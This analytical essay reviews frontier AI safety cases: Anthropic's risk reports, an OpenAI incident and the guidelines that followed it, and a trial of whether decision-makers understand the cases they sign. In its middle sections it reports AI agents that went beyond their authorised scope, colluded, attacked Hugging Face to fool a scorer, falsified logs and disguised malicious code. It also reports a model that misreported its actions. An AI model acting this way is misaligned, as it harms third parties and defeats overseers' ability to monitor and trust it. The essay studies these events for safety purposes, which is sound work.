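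This is a fair criticism. Even if one employee in six had thought the model could soon replace a junior researcher, 16 randomly chosen employees would all have said no about 5 percent of the time. The staff's estimates of how much the model already raised their productivity also varied widely, from 30 to 700 percent. They did give reasons for their verdict, such as the model's trouble managing week-long tasks with ordinary ambiguity, and Anthropic could have built tests around them. A safety case can fail to justify its conclusion even when the system is safe, so METR's finding leaves open whether Anthropic's conclusion was true.

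### The August report

Anthropic raised its risk estimates as its models improved. In an April update on Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model than Opus 4.6, Anthropic (2026) still called the risk very low but judged it higher than for earlier models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in its next full report, published in August, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The August report covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model that Anthropic calls Model 2.

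The August report defines misalignment more carefully than the February one. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a computation inside a model is misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic adds that such understanding might require interpretability tools that do not yet exist. The safety claim is therefore now explicitly about how the model produces its outputs, even when the outputs look harmless. Anthropic's evidence for this claim still comes largely from the model's behaviour and written reasoning.

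The definition also excludes honest mistakes, which the February report counted when they happened in high-stakes situations. The two ratings therefore don't measure exactly the same thing, and the real increase may be larger than the change of label suggests.

Anthropic reorganised the argument into eight claims. It divides the risk from naturally arising misalignment on its eight pathways into three parts, and breaks each part down in the same way:

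risk = chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that nobody prevents

| Type of misalignment | Chance | Harm | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | High, because Anthropic has seen it | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low in combination with the harm | (rated with the chance) | Low |

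The other claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the eight pathways cover the risk well enough, and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

This is clearer than the February version, because a critic can dispute one cell without disputing the rest. But the multiplication works only if each factor takes the others into account. thezvi objects that if pervasive misalignment remained unknown, Anthropic must have failed to detect it, and would probably have failed to prevent the harm too. The objection seems right, and Anthropic itself accepts that many of its claims would fail together if the models had strong covert abilities. It also worries that it may be wrong about those abilities.

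Thezvi also doubts that eight pathways can represent all the others. Anthropic planned its defences with these eight in mind, so doing well against them may be weak evidence that the defences would stop a ninth that nobody expected. Machine-learning engineers set aside test data for the same reason. Anthropic could ask outsiders to devise new pathways and judge its existing defences against those.

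### Why the rating went up

According to thezvi, Anthropic's claims still imply that the risk on the eight pathways is very low, but the company chose "low" out of caution because its uncertainty had grown. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) likewise reports that Anthropic thought its arguments would probably still support "very low".

This is less odd than it sounds. The total risk depends on how likely the argument is to be sound:

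total risk = *s* × (risk if the argument is sound) + (1 − *s*) × (risk if it is not)

Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent if the argument is sound and 5 percent if it is not. With 95 percent confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 0.35 percent. If confidence falls to 80 percent, the overall risk rises to about 1.1 percent, even though the argument's claims are the same. An incident that weakens trust in the reasoning can therefore raise the estimated risk more than any one finding about a model.

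However, the arguments don't support a rating of "very low" for the whole category. Thezvi points out that Anthropic rates one part of it, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", and the total risk can't be lower than the risk from one part.

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, identifies a test by AISI as the main reason for the change. The test had led to a cybersecurity incident involving Mythos 5, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report. It was therefore right not to keep the old rating, because it did not yet have an explanation of what the model had done.

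The August rating for automated research was also "low". Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident than before, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements in the models. METR had criticised the same weakness in the spring.

Thezvi's list of problems that Anthropic disclosed in August includes training that exposed models' chains of thought to grading, which can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. In February, Anthropic had supported its claim about hidden reasoning partly by saying that it did not directly reward models for making their reasoning look a particular way. If the exposure affected Opus 4.6, that support was weaker than readers had been led to believe.

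### An incident that nobody had noticed

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which a model might have had internet access. In a later assessment, Anthropic (2026) explains that the search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026 involving an early version of Opus 4.6.

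The incident happened before the February report and METR's reviews of it. It does not show that Opus 4.6 had a dangerous hidden goal, because evaluators run such tests to see whether a model can break into systems, and a model may mistake a real target for a simulated one. It also happened in an evaluation, so it does not contradict METR's point about weeks of public use.

This case does count against the assumption that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour. The company took about seven months to find it, even though the model had apparently not tried to hide it from later readers of the transcript. thezvi had made the same objection about the first three incidents. Several of the February claims rely on the absence of known incidents as evidence that the model is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how good the search for incidents is, and the February report gives no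 estimate of how many a search would miss.

Anthropic found the additional transcripts in August while collecting material to share with METR, so preparing for outside scrutiny helped expose the gap. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers external review of risk reports. Since April, Anthropic has also let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in who sits on the company's board, request such reviews and approve the reviewers. According to thezvi, the trust did not request a review of the August report.

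## OpenAI's July 2026 incident and its proposal for training

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing models as AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in breaking into software, and had switched off some of their safeguards for the tests. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of those then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and got into its systems. About 95 percent of the attackers ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had released.

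OpenAI describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks. This doesn't explain why the agents acted as they did, and a later safety argument needs that explanation. Clearer instructions might prevent a repeat if the agents misunderstood their limits, but OpenAI would need a different remedy if they understood the limits and went ahead anyway.

### The investigators' answer

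Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to establish why the agents did it. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, whose objection to safety cases came up earlier, works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August. They worked mainly from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs, including the chains of thought. A "motive" here means a purpose that an agent wrote in its reasoning and that fits what it did.

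An answer was already in circulation. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. Wijk and colleagues reached a different one:

1. Many agents had a task that nobody could complete as instructed. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be broken into through the weakness that the agent has to use.
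2. The agents worked out by another route the piece of data that counted as a correct answer.
3. After reading the published paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in the wrong way.
4. They looked for ways to fool this scorer, and hoped that records held at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked.

The agents were wrong about the scorer. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not set up any transcript check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer it already had. Someone who knew how the test worked but saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to understand why they kept going. The agents' messages and reasoning showed the false belief that explained their behavior.

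Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Most agents had several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to tasks, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords and keys | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
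| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model also assigned each agent a main motive. For about 60 percent of the agents, it was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30 percent it was to find solutions or records of other runs.

The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely. If the model had mislabeled 15 of the 60 agents, the two motives would be tied at 45 each. A mistake of that size is possible, because an agent looking for records of other runs might have wanted either a solution or a clue about the scorer. Many agents also had no clear idea how the attack would help and joined hoping to find something useful.

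The agents' actions are better evidence than the labels. The agents already had answers but did not rely on them, and in the day or so before the attack, most of their joint work went into making an improperly obtained answer look legitimate. So it is fairly safe to conclude that the scorer was the group's main concern. It is less clear why any particular agent joined.

### Other explanations

The transcripts count against another suggestion in Fortune's article, that the models did not know they were hacking and were just completing a task. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues often found agents writing that the attack was outside their task, and found none that had concluded it was part of the task. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."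 One agent refused to take part, and a few held back from particular steps, but such doubts rarely changed what the agents did, so clearer instructions alone would probably not have stopped them.

Another possibility is that the agents were following orders, since some of them assigned work to others. Only 25 of the 100 seem to have joined because of an assignment. But one researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to cooperate with each other in certain cases, which might have made them treat a request from an unfamiliar agent as an instruction.

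A reader responding to Cotra's article in Planned Obsolescence proposed a simpler explanation, that the system tries very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator become useful ways of doing so. This explains much of what happened, but it fits less well with agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information only others could use. Some of them had little to lose because they expected the scorer to reject them anyway. Others shared discoveries with no clear benefit to themselves, which looks more like a learned habit of cooperation than single-minded pursuit of a score.

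An experiment could help separate these explanations. OpenAI could repeat the exercise in a sealed simulation and tell the agents that nobody would read their transcripts. If they then submitted their answers and left everything else alone, the false belief would be the likely cause. But OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model after the incident, and says that even its own researchers could not use it. That was a sensible precaution, though it meant the investigators could not test the model, only study what it had written and done.

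### Whether the agents' reasoning is good evidence

The investigators' account is only as reliable as the chains of thought it is based on. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether chains of thought are complete. They added a hint to multiple-choice questions, as in the kind of check described earlier. When the hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1's reasoning mentioned it 39 percent of the time.

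Those rates can't be carried over directly to different models working for days on hard problems. As an illustration, though, suppose that the agents at OpenAI also mentioned only a quarter of the things that influenced them. The 21 agents that wrote about helping others would then imply a true number of about:

21 / 0.25 = 84

A low count in the table is therefore weak evidence that a motive was rare. A high count is more informative, because an agent that repeatedly writes about the scorer and then acts on what it wrote is probably concerned with the scorer.

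There are also reasons to trust these texts more than the 2025 experiment would suggest. A model can use a hint without writing anything down, but an attack lasting days takes long chains of planning, and Anthropic argued in its February report that a model has to write out reasoning of that kind. Much of the reasoning was also incriminating, and a model writing to look good would be unlikely to note that it was exceeding its authority.

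The agents do not seem to have tried to falsify their reasoning either. At least 20 percent showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7 percent managed to falsify small parts of it, but they took little interest in altering their chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues are not sure why, but they suggest that the agents may have learned in training that scorers don't look there, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. Investigators would normally trust a log of what somebody did over that person's account of why, but in this case some agents had tried to tamper with the log.

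The investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about hiding from people, as opposed to automated checks. This doesn't prove much about what the agents did not think, because models leave so much out of their reasoning. The investigators also found that no agent tried to alert a human, though three to six considered it. The finding that none tried is more secure because it is about actions, so it doesn't depend on the reasoning being complete.

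Another reason for doubt is that GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, did most of the analysis. The investigators used it because they could not have read 1,300 transcripts of that length in six days. Its analysis tended to reflect the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, an agent had deceptively labelled a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as routine diagnostics, and the analysis did not plainly call this deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies, but they say they might have missed them.

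Outsiders can check little of this because OpenAI let the investigators quote 30 raw excerpts of reasoning and had them paraphrase the rest, partly because the text might reveal trade secrets. In a thread archived by The Code, someone who appears to be one of the investigators claims a "pretty good aggregate understanding" of the reasoning on some important topics but expects such work to get harder.

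According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI has found that its models become harder to monitor as they become more capable. Training can accidentally make this worse. *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training* reports that OpenAI disclosed in May 2026 that it had inadvertently graded the chains of thought of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI reported no clear sign that this had made them harder to monitor. Anthropic's similar lapse raised the same worry. If a model did learn to tidy up its chain of thought, an investigation like the one in August would find much less.

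### What OpenAI wants a training safety case to cover

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for safety during training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

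The guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of incidents. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* divides the safeguards into three groups. Alignment training should make the model less inclined to misbehave, containment should limit what it can reach, and monitoring should catch what the other two miss. Many of the measures correspond to something that happened in July:

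| What happened in July | What the guidelines recommend |
|---|---|
| Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. | Check and clean the training tasks, with AI agents and by hand. Don't reward models for exploiting flaws in a task, and penalise attempts. |
| Agents communicated and escaped through a service that they shared. | Attack the sandboxes, and every service the model can reach, to find the gaps first. |
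| Some agents falsified parts of their transcripts. | Store transcripts so that nobody can change them later. |
| Agents wrote down why they were attacking. | Keep automated graders from seeing the chain of thought. |
| The attack went on for days. | Monitor runs live, alert someone on call, and pause the run automatically if necessary. |

Some of these measures would be less effective than they appear in the table. Penalties only work on cheating that the grader notices, so they could favour cheating that is harder to notice. Permanent storage keeps an agent from editing its transcript afterwards, but Wijk and colleagues found no agent that had succeeded at this. The agents that did tamper had made a tool appear to return something it had not, and permanent storage would preserve the false entry. To prevent false entries, OpenAI would have to record each action from somewhere the agent can't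 interfere.

The guidelines also apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of models inside or outside the company. The July attack, which helped to inspire the safety case, took place during tests, so on a narrow reading the safety case would not cover a repeat of it. OpenAI's other new rules do cover tests.

### Who judges the case

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers would review each safety case, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any of them could veto the training run. The managers in charge of a run would be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews.

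Individual vetoes make it harder for a majority to override one sceptic. But all the reviewers work for the company that wants the model, and a research manager might review a case she is also accountable for. Nuclear power and rail rely on an outside regulator instead. The performance reviews could give managers who answer for incidents a reason to prevent them, but also a reason not to look for ones that nobody has noticed.

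thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure that the guidelines would be enough but thought that they would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them. The same post covers OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra. In tests the model had pushed ahead without permission, and had not always been honest with users about which actions it had taken. OpenAI did not need to know why. For a decision to hold a model back, behavioural evidence of a problem is enough. A decision to go ahead is more demanding, since a developer has to argue that the problem won't appear in situations it has not tested.

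### Whether the guidelines ask why a model behaves as it does

The guidelines mostly do not require developers to explain a model's decisions, at least before a training run begins. A developer could clean its training tasks, strengthen its sandboxes and staff an alert system without being able to explain anything the model does. As the Indian Express and IT之家 describe them, the guidelines are closer to a list of precautions than an argument. Buhl and colleagues' sketch, by contrast, sets a limit on risk and then argues that the system stays below it. With only a list, a reviewer can confirm that each precaution is in place but not whether together they are enough.

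Explanation matters in three parts of the proposal. First, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds at which they block the run. This concerns how the model arrives at its good behaviour, which good test results alone can't show. Second, developers should keep graders away from the chain of thought, to protect the main source of future explanations. Third, developers have a duty to investigate incidents.

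The developer can use such an investigation to correct the safety argument, much as Waymo's account of its school bus fault showed engineers what to change. The guidelines also recommend tracing every use of a misaligned model, such as producing training data or grading other models, so that the developer can undo the effects. This tracing depends more on good records than on understanding the model.

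### What changed in OpenAI's argument

Before July, OpenAI had relied heavily on sandboxes to contain its agents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, concludes from the incident that sandboxing alone cannot contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors them in most settings. It also keeps testing its defences with teams of its strongest models, which try to escape or to contact agents they should be isolated from. It tests with teams because the agents in the incident had cooperated, and a sandbox that can hold one agent may not hold hundreds that share what they learn.

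The new monitoring is partly a response to OpenAI's own failures. OpenAI's technical report records that agents had been communicating in unexpected ways since May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited the incident as a reason to strengthen safeguards throughout training. The company held back its largest planned run until it had more evidence of alignment. Under the new system, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which review the model's actions and any available reasoning. Staff are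 expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

OpenAI tested this system by replaying the July records through it. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had built the system with that attack in mind. A new incident in September was a fairer test. Containment failed again when a model in training found a way onto the internet, but the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

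This evidence supports a control argument because the replay would have given the same result even if the agents had been pursuing a different goal. The investigators' account of why the agents acted as they did was more useful for showing that some precautions, such as clearer instructions or better-hidden answers, would not be enough.

OpenAI wrote in November that it had introduced safety cases as part of its process. None of them appears to have been public by early December. The company did bring in outsiders. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that it signed agreements on 16 November with four organisations, whose work OpenAI describes as "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Goodfire, will study the models' internal workings. Another, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess four claims about subversion, meaning covert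 work against the developer's intentions:

- **Claim:** training did not encourage it.
  - *Needs explanatory evidence about what the training rewarded.*
- **Claim:** strong tests do not draw it out.
  - *Needs behavioural evidence.*
- **Claim:** models have not attempted it while working inside the company.
  - *Rests on a track record.*
- **Claim:** the reasoning behind it would be detectable.
  - *Needs evidence that the chain of thought is faithful enough to monitor.*

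Like Anthropic's record of incidents, the track record is only as reliable as the methods used to detect misbehaviour, so it depends on the claim about reasoning.

thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that the arrangement falls short of the access at the level of an employee that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. It may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so readers would at least know that evidence was missing.

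### The cause in training

Apollo's claim about training concerns the largest gap in the account of the July incident. Wijk and colleagues explain why agents willing to ignore their limits for the sake of a score attacked Hugging Face, but not how the agents became willing. That question was outside the agreed scope, and OpenAI removed some details of the main model's training from the published report. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR expects this to take weeks or months.

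Without that work, OpenAI can't be confident that cleaner training tasks will make its next model safer. If the agents learned to cheat because earlier tasks had rewarded it, cleaning the tasks should help. If they learned it from cooperating with other agents, or from training that rewarded persistence in general, the next model could still cheat even if all its tasks were sound. OpenAI could check this by training two smaller models, one on the original tasks and one on the cleaned ones, and giving both an impossible test.

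An explanation of the cause also cannot determine how much risk is tolerable. InfoCom reports that on or shortly before 1 December, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed common capability limits for the industry. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models passed a limit, and the criteria for passing the first limit would focus on how well people can monitor the models. As with the lender's threshold, somebody would still have to decide how many missed harmful actions are acceptable. The proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what role governments would play.

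## A trial of whether decision-makers understand the safety case they sign

Under OpenAI's training guidelines, any of several senior managers could veto a training run after reviewing its safety case. The veto protects people only if the managers understand what they are reviewing. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check that understanding in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, and tried part of it on an imaginary company. Barrett also led the 2025 work on measuring confidence in safety cases. That work used Assurance 2.0, a method co-developed by Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London.

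### Safety cases that nobody has thought through

Barrett and colleagues think a good safety case is becoming less reliable as evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. Companies are in a hurry, which leaves less time for scrutiny, and AI tools can produce documents that look coherent even if nobody has worked through the reasoning.

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, expects readers of a safety case to have trouble noticing when they don't understand it. Psychologists have found that people often believe they understand how something works until someone asks them to explain it step by step. A manager who reads a fluent safety case may have the same illusion. Bloomfield also borrows the term "epistemic debt", which research on programmers who use AI applies to accumulating working code without the understanding needed to repair it. A company with an AI-written safety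 case could be in a similar position after an accident, when it needs to know which assumption failed.

There was little evidence in 2025 that AI tools wrote these arguments well. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works on the subject for NASA. Eight described tests of the tools' performance, but Graydon and Lehman found none convincing. In some tests, a model answered questions about notation that online manuals explain. In others, it had to reproduce small examples from academic papers, which it might have seen in training. Graydon and Lehman also doubt that the tools would save much money, because thinking through a safety case is harder than typing it.

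Models have improved greatly since then, but better models don't remove Bloomfield's worry. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases* (2025), he asked whether people write good safety cases because of the struggle or in spite of it. If engineers learn about the system by struggling to write its safety case, a company that uses an AI tool to write a flawless one could end up knowing less than if its engineers had written a clumsy one.

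### What it means to understand something

Barrett and colleagues take their idea of understanding from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. In *Models in Scientific Understanding* (2018), she describes it as endorsing, on reflection, a connected network of commitments. The network must be grounded in fact, respond to evidence, and let a person draw conclusions and perhaps act. On this account, a manager who can recite every claim in a safety case may still not understand it. She must also be able to say, for instance, what follows if a claim is false.

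Elgin also holds that people often understand things through statements that are not true. A review of her book *True Enough* gives the example of astronomers who treat planets as single points when they calculate orbits. She calls such simplifications "felicitous falsehoods", and argues in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022) that too much information can hide the patterns a person needs to see.

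Whether a simplification is true enough depends on its use. Suppose engineers treat a robot's arm as perfectly rigid when they calculate how close it will come to a worker, but the real arm bends by up to 2 millimetres. The simplification is harmless if the planned gap is 200 millimetres, but dangerous if the arm has to stop 1 millimetre from someone's hand. The engineers can tell which case applies because they know how large the error is.

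### The two documents

The method requires a decision-maker to understand four things. For a company that might adopt an AI coding agent, they would be:

- **The decision:** what the company is deciding, and what happens if it gets the decision wrong.
- **The frame:** why it is asking this question and not another, such as whether to train its programmers better.
- **The safety justification:** the claims, arguments and evidence that the agent is safe enough.
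- **The system in its setting:** the agent, its permissions, the products that will contain its code, and the people who work near them.

A manager who misunderstands the frame might answer the wrong question, even if they understand the other three perfectly.

Experts on the system write the first document, the Understanding Basis. They build on a safety case in the claims, arguments, evidence format, and argue that the understanding in the case is good enough for the decision. They have to show that the argument is coherent and survives attempts to refute it, that it rests on trustworthy evidence, and that its simplifications are true enough. They also compare it with outside knowledge and explain any differences. A misleading case can be very coherent, so they check whether theirs is coherent only because they left out awkward facts or drew the system's boundary too narrowly.

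The decision-maker writes the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement, in which she claims that she understands enough to make this decision. For each of the four things, she has to show that she can reason from the evidence to the main claims, explain them in her own words, predict the effect of a change, challenge weak points, and say how the case would have to be revised. She can rely on an expert for some parts, but she must know what each part contributes to the case and why she should trust the expert.

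She also lists what she does not understand and notes whether her decision depends on each item. If it doesn't, she can leave the gap. Otherwise she must fill it, justify relying on someone else, or treat it as a reason not to decide.

### A robot company and its coding agent

The trial was set at RobotCorp, a fictional maker of robots that share workspaces with people, for example in car factories. Its chief executive wanted to speed up programming with a coding agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5. A team of four spent 12 weeks playing the experts and the decision-makers. They focused on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal that the company does not share.

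The team started from a published safety case in which DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 could not cause severe harm by scheming because it was not stealthy enough and did not know enough about its own situation. RobotCorp could not rely on this argument because it covered only use inside Google. Outside reviewers had also assumed that "severe harm" meant losses of more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million or a single death. The reviewers had also found objections that the argument did not address.

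The team then narrowed RobotCorp's decision from whether to let all its staff use Gemini 2.5 to whether to let product developers use a coding agent, and finally to whether to pay for more safety work before deciding on deployment. They also widened the system under examination to include the robots and RobotCorp's software development. The new safety case no longer depended mainly on the model's inability to scheme. For example, one added branch covered physical limits on the robots that would hold regardless of the code they ran.

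The team tested four simplifications in DeepMind's argument to see whether they were true enough for RobotCorp, and none were. One was the assumption that an AI system's stealth is like a human's. Unlike the bend in a robot's arm, the error in that assumption has not been measured. A comparison with British government guidance on insider threats showed that RobotCorp's case had also not considered that the agent might manipulate employees or help an outsider get into the company's systems. The team ran out of time to follow up on these gaps.

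Barrett and colleagues conclude that the analyses of understanding drove the engineering, but their timeline only partly supports this. The team narrowed the decision to product developers after reviewing the objections to DeepMind's case, before they searched for simplifications or consulted the guidance on insiders. Reviewing objections is ordinary safety work. No second team worked on the same problem with a conventional safety case, so the trial can't show how much the new analyses added.

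### The tests of understanding

The team devised tests for each of the four things. These are some of the tests for the system in its setting:

| Ability | Test | To pass |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | With the safety case closed, reconstruct how the agent could cause each kind of harm. | Match the case, and defend anything extra. |
| Explain | Write one page about the system and its risks for a production-line worker. | A non-specialist can answer basic questions after reading it. |
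| Predict | Say how the risks would change in six situations that an expert has kept secret. | Give at least five correct or well-reasoned answers. |
| Challenge | Find the errors that an expert has planted in a plausible analysis, without knowing how many there are. | Find and explain all of them. |
| Revise | Suppose that a key measurement is unreliable. Say which claims weaken and what the smallest repair would be. | Follow the Assurance 2.0 rules on confidence. |

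The planted errors are probably the best protection against AI-written documents, because a reader who merely finds the text fluent will miss them. The other tests are easier to pass without understanding the safety case. If each of the six predictions had only two possible answers, someone guessing at random would get at least five right about 11 percent of the time. The test of reasoning mostly rewards agreement with the safety case, so a manager who has accepted one of the case's mistakes could still pass. The manager also marks her own answers on several tests about the decision and its frame.

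Each team member drafted part of a statement for one of the four things, but nobody took the tests. The most revealing results are the members' lists of what they did not understand. RobotCorp's main safety claim was that the chance of unacceptable harm over three months would be below 1 in 10,000. The member responsible for the decision wrote that they did not understand at all where this number came from, and that the decision depended on it. The safety case never derives the number, so the list had exposed a gap that no expert could fill by claiming to know better.

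The same member did not understand what declining or delaying deployment would cost RobotCorp. That is a serious gap in a decision about whether to fund deployment, and the team acknowledge that they never compared costs and benefits.

The list of gaps for the choice of frame was empty. Barrett and colleagues mention other ways to make programming cheaper, including training and outsourcing, but do not say why RobotCorp preferred an AI agent. The empty list therefore seems more likely to reflect too little searching than complete understanding.

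### Whether this is more paperwork

The trial is weak evidence that the method would work in a real company. The authors played every role, so no manager had to admit ignorance in front of colleagues or delay a product she wanted to sell. Much of the evidence in the safety case did not exist yet. Arcadia Impact (2026), which ran the research programme, advertised it as eight hours a week of unpaid work. At that rate, four people would have worked 384 hours over the 12 weeks, or about ten weeks of full-time work for one person.

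An obvious objection is that the method adds two more documents when there are already too many that people understand poorly. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommends that safety cases go back to being documents that the operators of nuclear sites use themselves, rather than "a paper exercise for regulatory approval". A Personal Understanding Statement could easily become another such exercise, for example if a busy manager asked an AI tool to write it. Safety engineers already complain about this kind of "paper safety".

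Barrett and colleagues answer part of this objection with a method that lets a team stop work on any branch of the argument as soon as a serious objection appears, which saves some writing. Some of the tests must also be done without automated help, and a manager alone in a room with an expert can't have an AI tool answer the questions. A company could keep the cost down by asking for those tests and the list of gaps and leaving out most of the rest.

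Large companies would find even this difficult. A chief executive might rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how anyone would show that such a chain of trust is justified. The chain is even weaker if the agent under assessment has helped to write the safety case. Under RobotCorp's case, nothing the agent writes counts as evidence until someone establishes it independently, and the agent must have no access to the case or the decision. But the team admit that the ban on access was only a policy, which the agent or an employee could break without anyone noticing.

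### Whether the signatory has to understand the model

The team member who covered the system wrote that they knew only the role of Gemini 2.5's internal architecture, and that this did not matter for the decision. Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) describes a stricter tradition, classical assurance, which requires a thorough understanding of a system's internal design and operation because testing alone can't give very high confidence.

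Which view is right for RobotCorp depends on how much protection exists outside the model. For physical injuries:

chance of harm = chance that dangerous code reaches a robot × chance that the physical limits fail to stop it

RobotCorp's safety case allows a 1 in 40,000 chance of unacceptable harm from scheming over three months. If the physical limits fail to stop dangerous code once in 1,000 times, the chance of dangerous code reaching a robot could be as high as 2.5 percent without exceeding that limit. To show this with 95 percent confidence from tests alone, RobotCorp would need about 120 independent three-month trials without a failure, which would be expensive but conceivable. Without the physical limits, it would need about 120,000 trials, so it would have to support the claim with something other than tests, such as an account of how the model works.

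The physical limits help less than this calculation suggests. A scheming model might look for dangerous movements that the limits allow, which would make the limits fail more often than they do with accidental faults. They also don't stop the agent from costing RobotCorp $10 million through its computer systems.

Elgin's account suggests that the signatory needs a simplified description of the model that is true enough for the claim she is relying on. A list of every number inside Gemini 2.5 would not help her, because it would hide the patterns that matter. She may need to know very little about the model if she relies on a robot's physical limits, but to rely on the model not scheming in untested situations, she needs an explanation of what produces its behaviour, or an expert who has one.

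For the most capable models, there may be no such expert. Barrett and colleagues suggest that knowing this could be useful. It would give the manager a reason to ask for a safety case that does not depend on the model's intentions. If her engineers could not write one, her list of gaps would have to include something that her decision depends on and nobody understands, and under the method's rules she should not sign.
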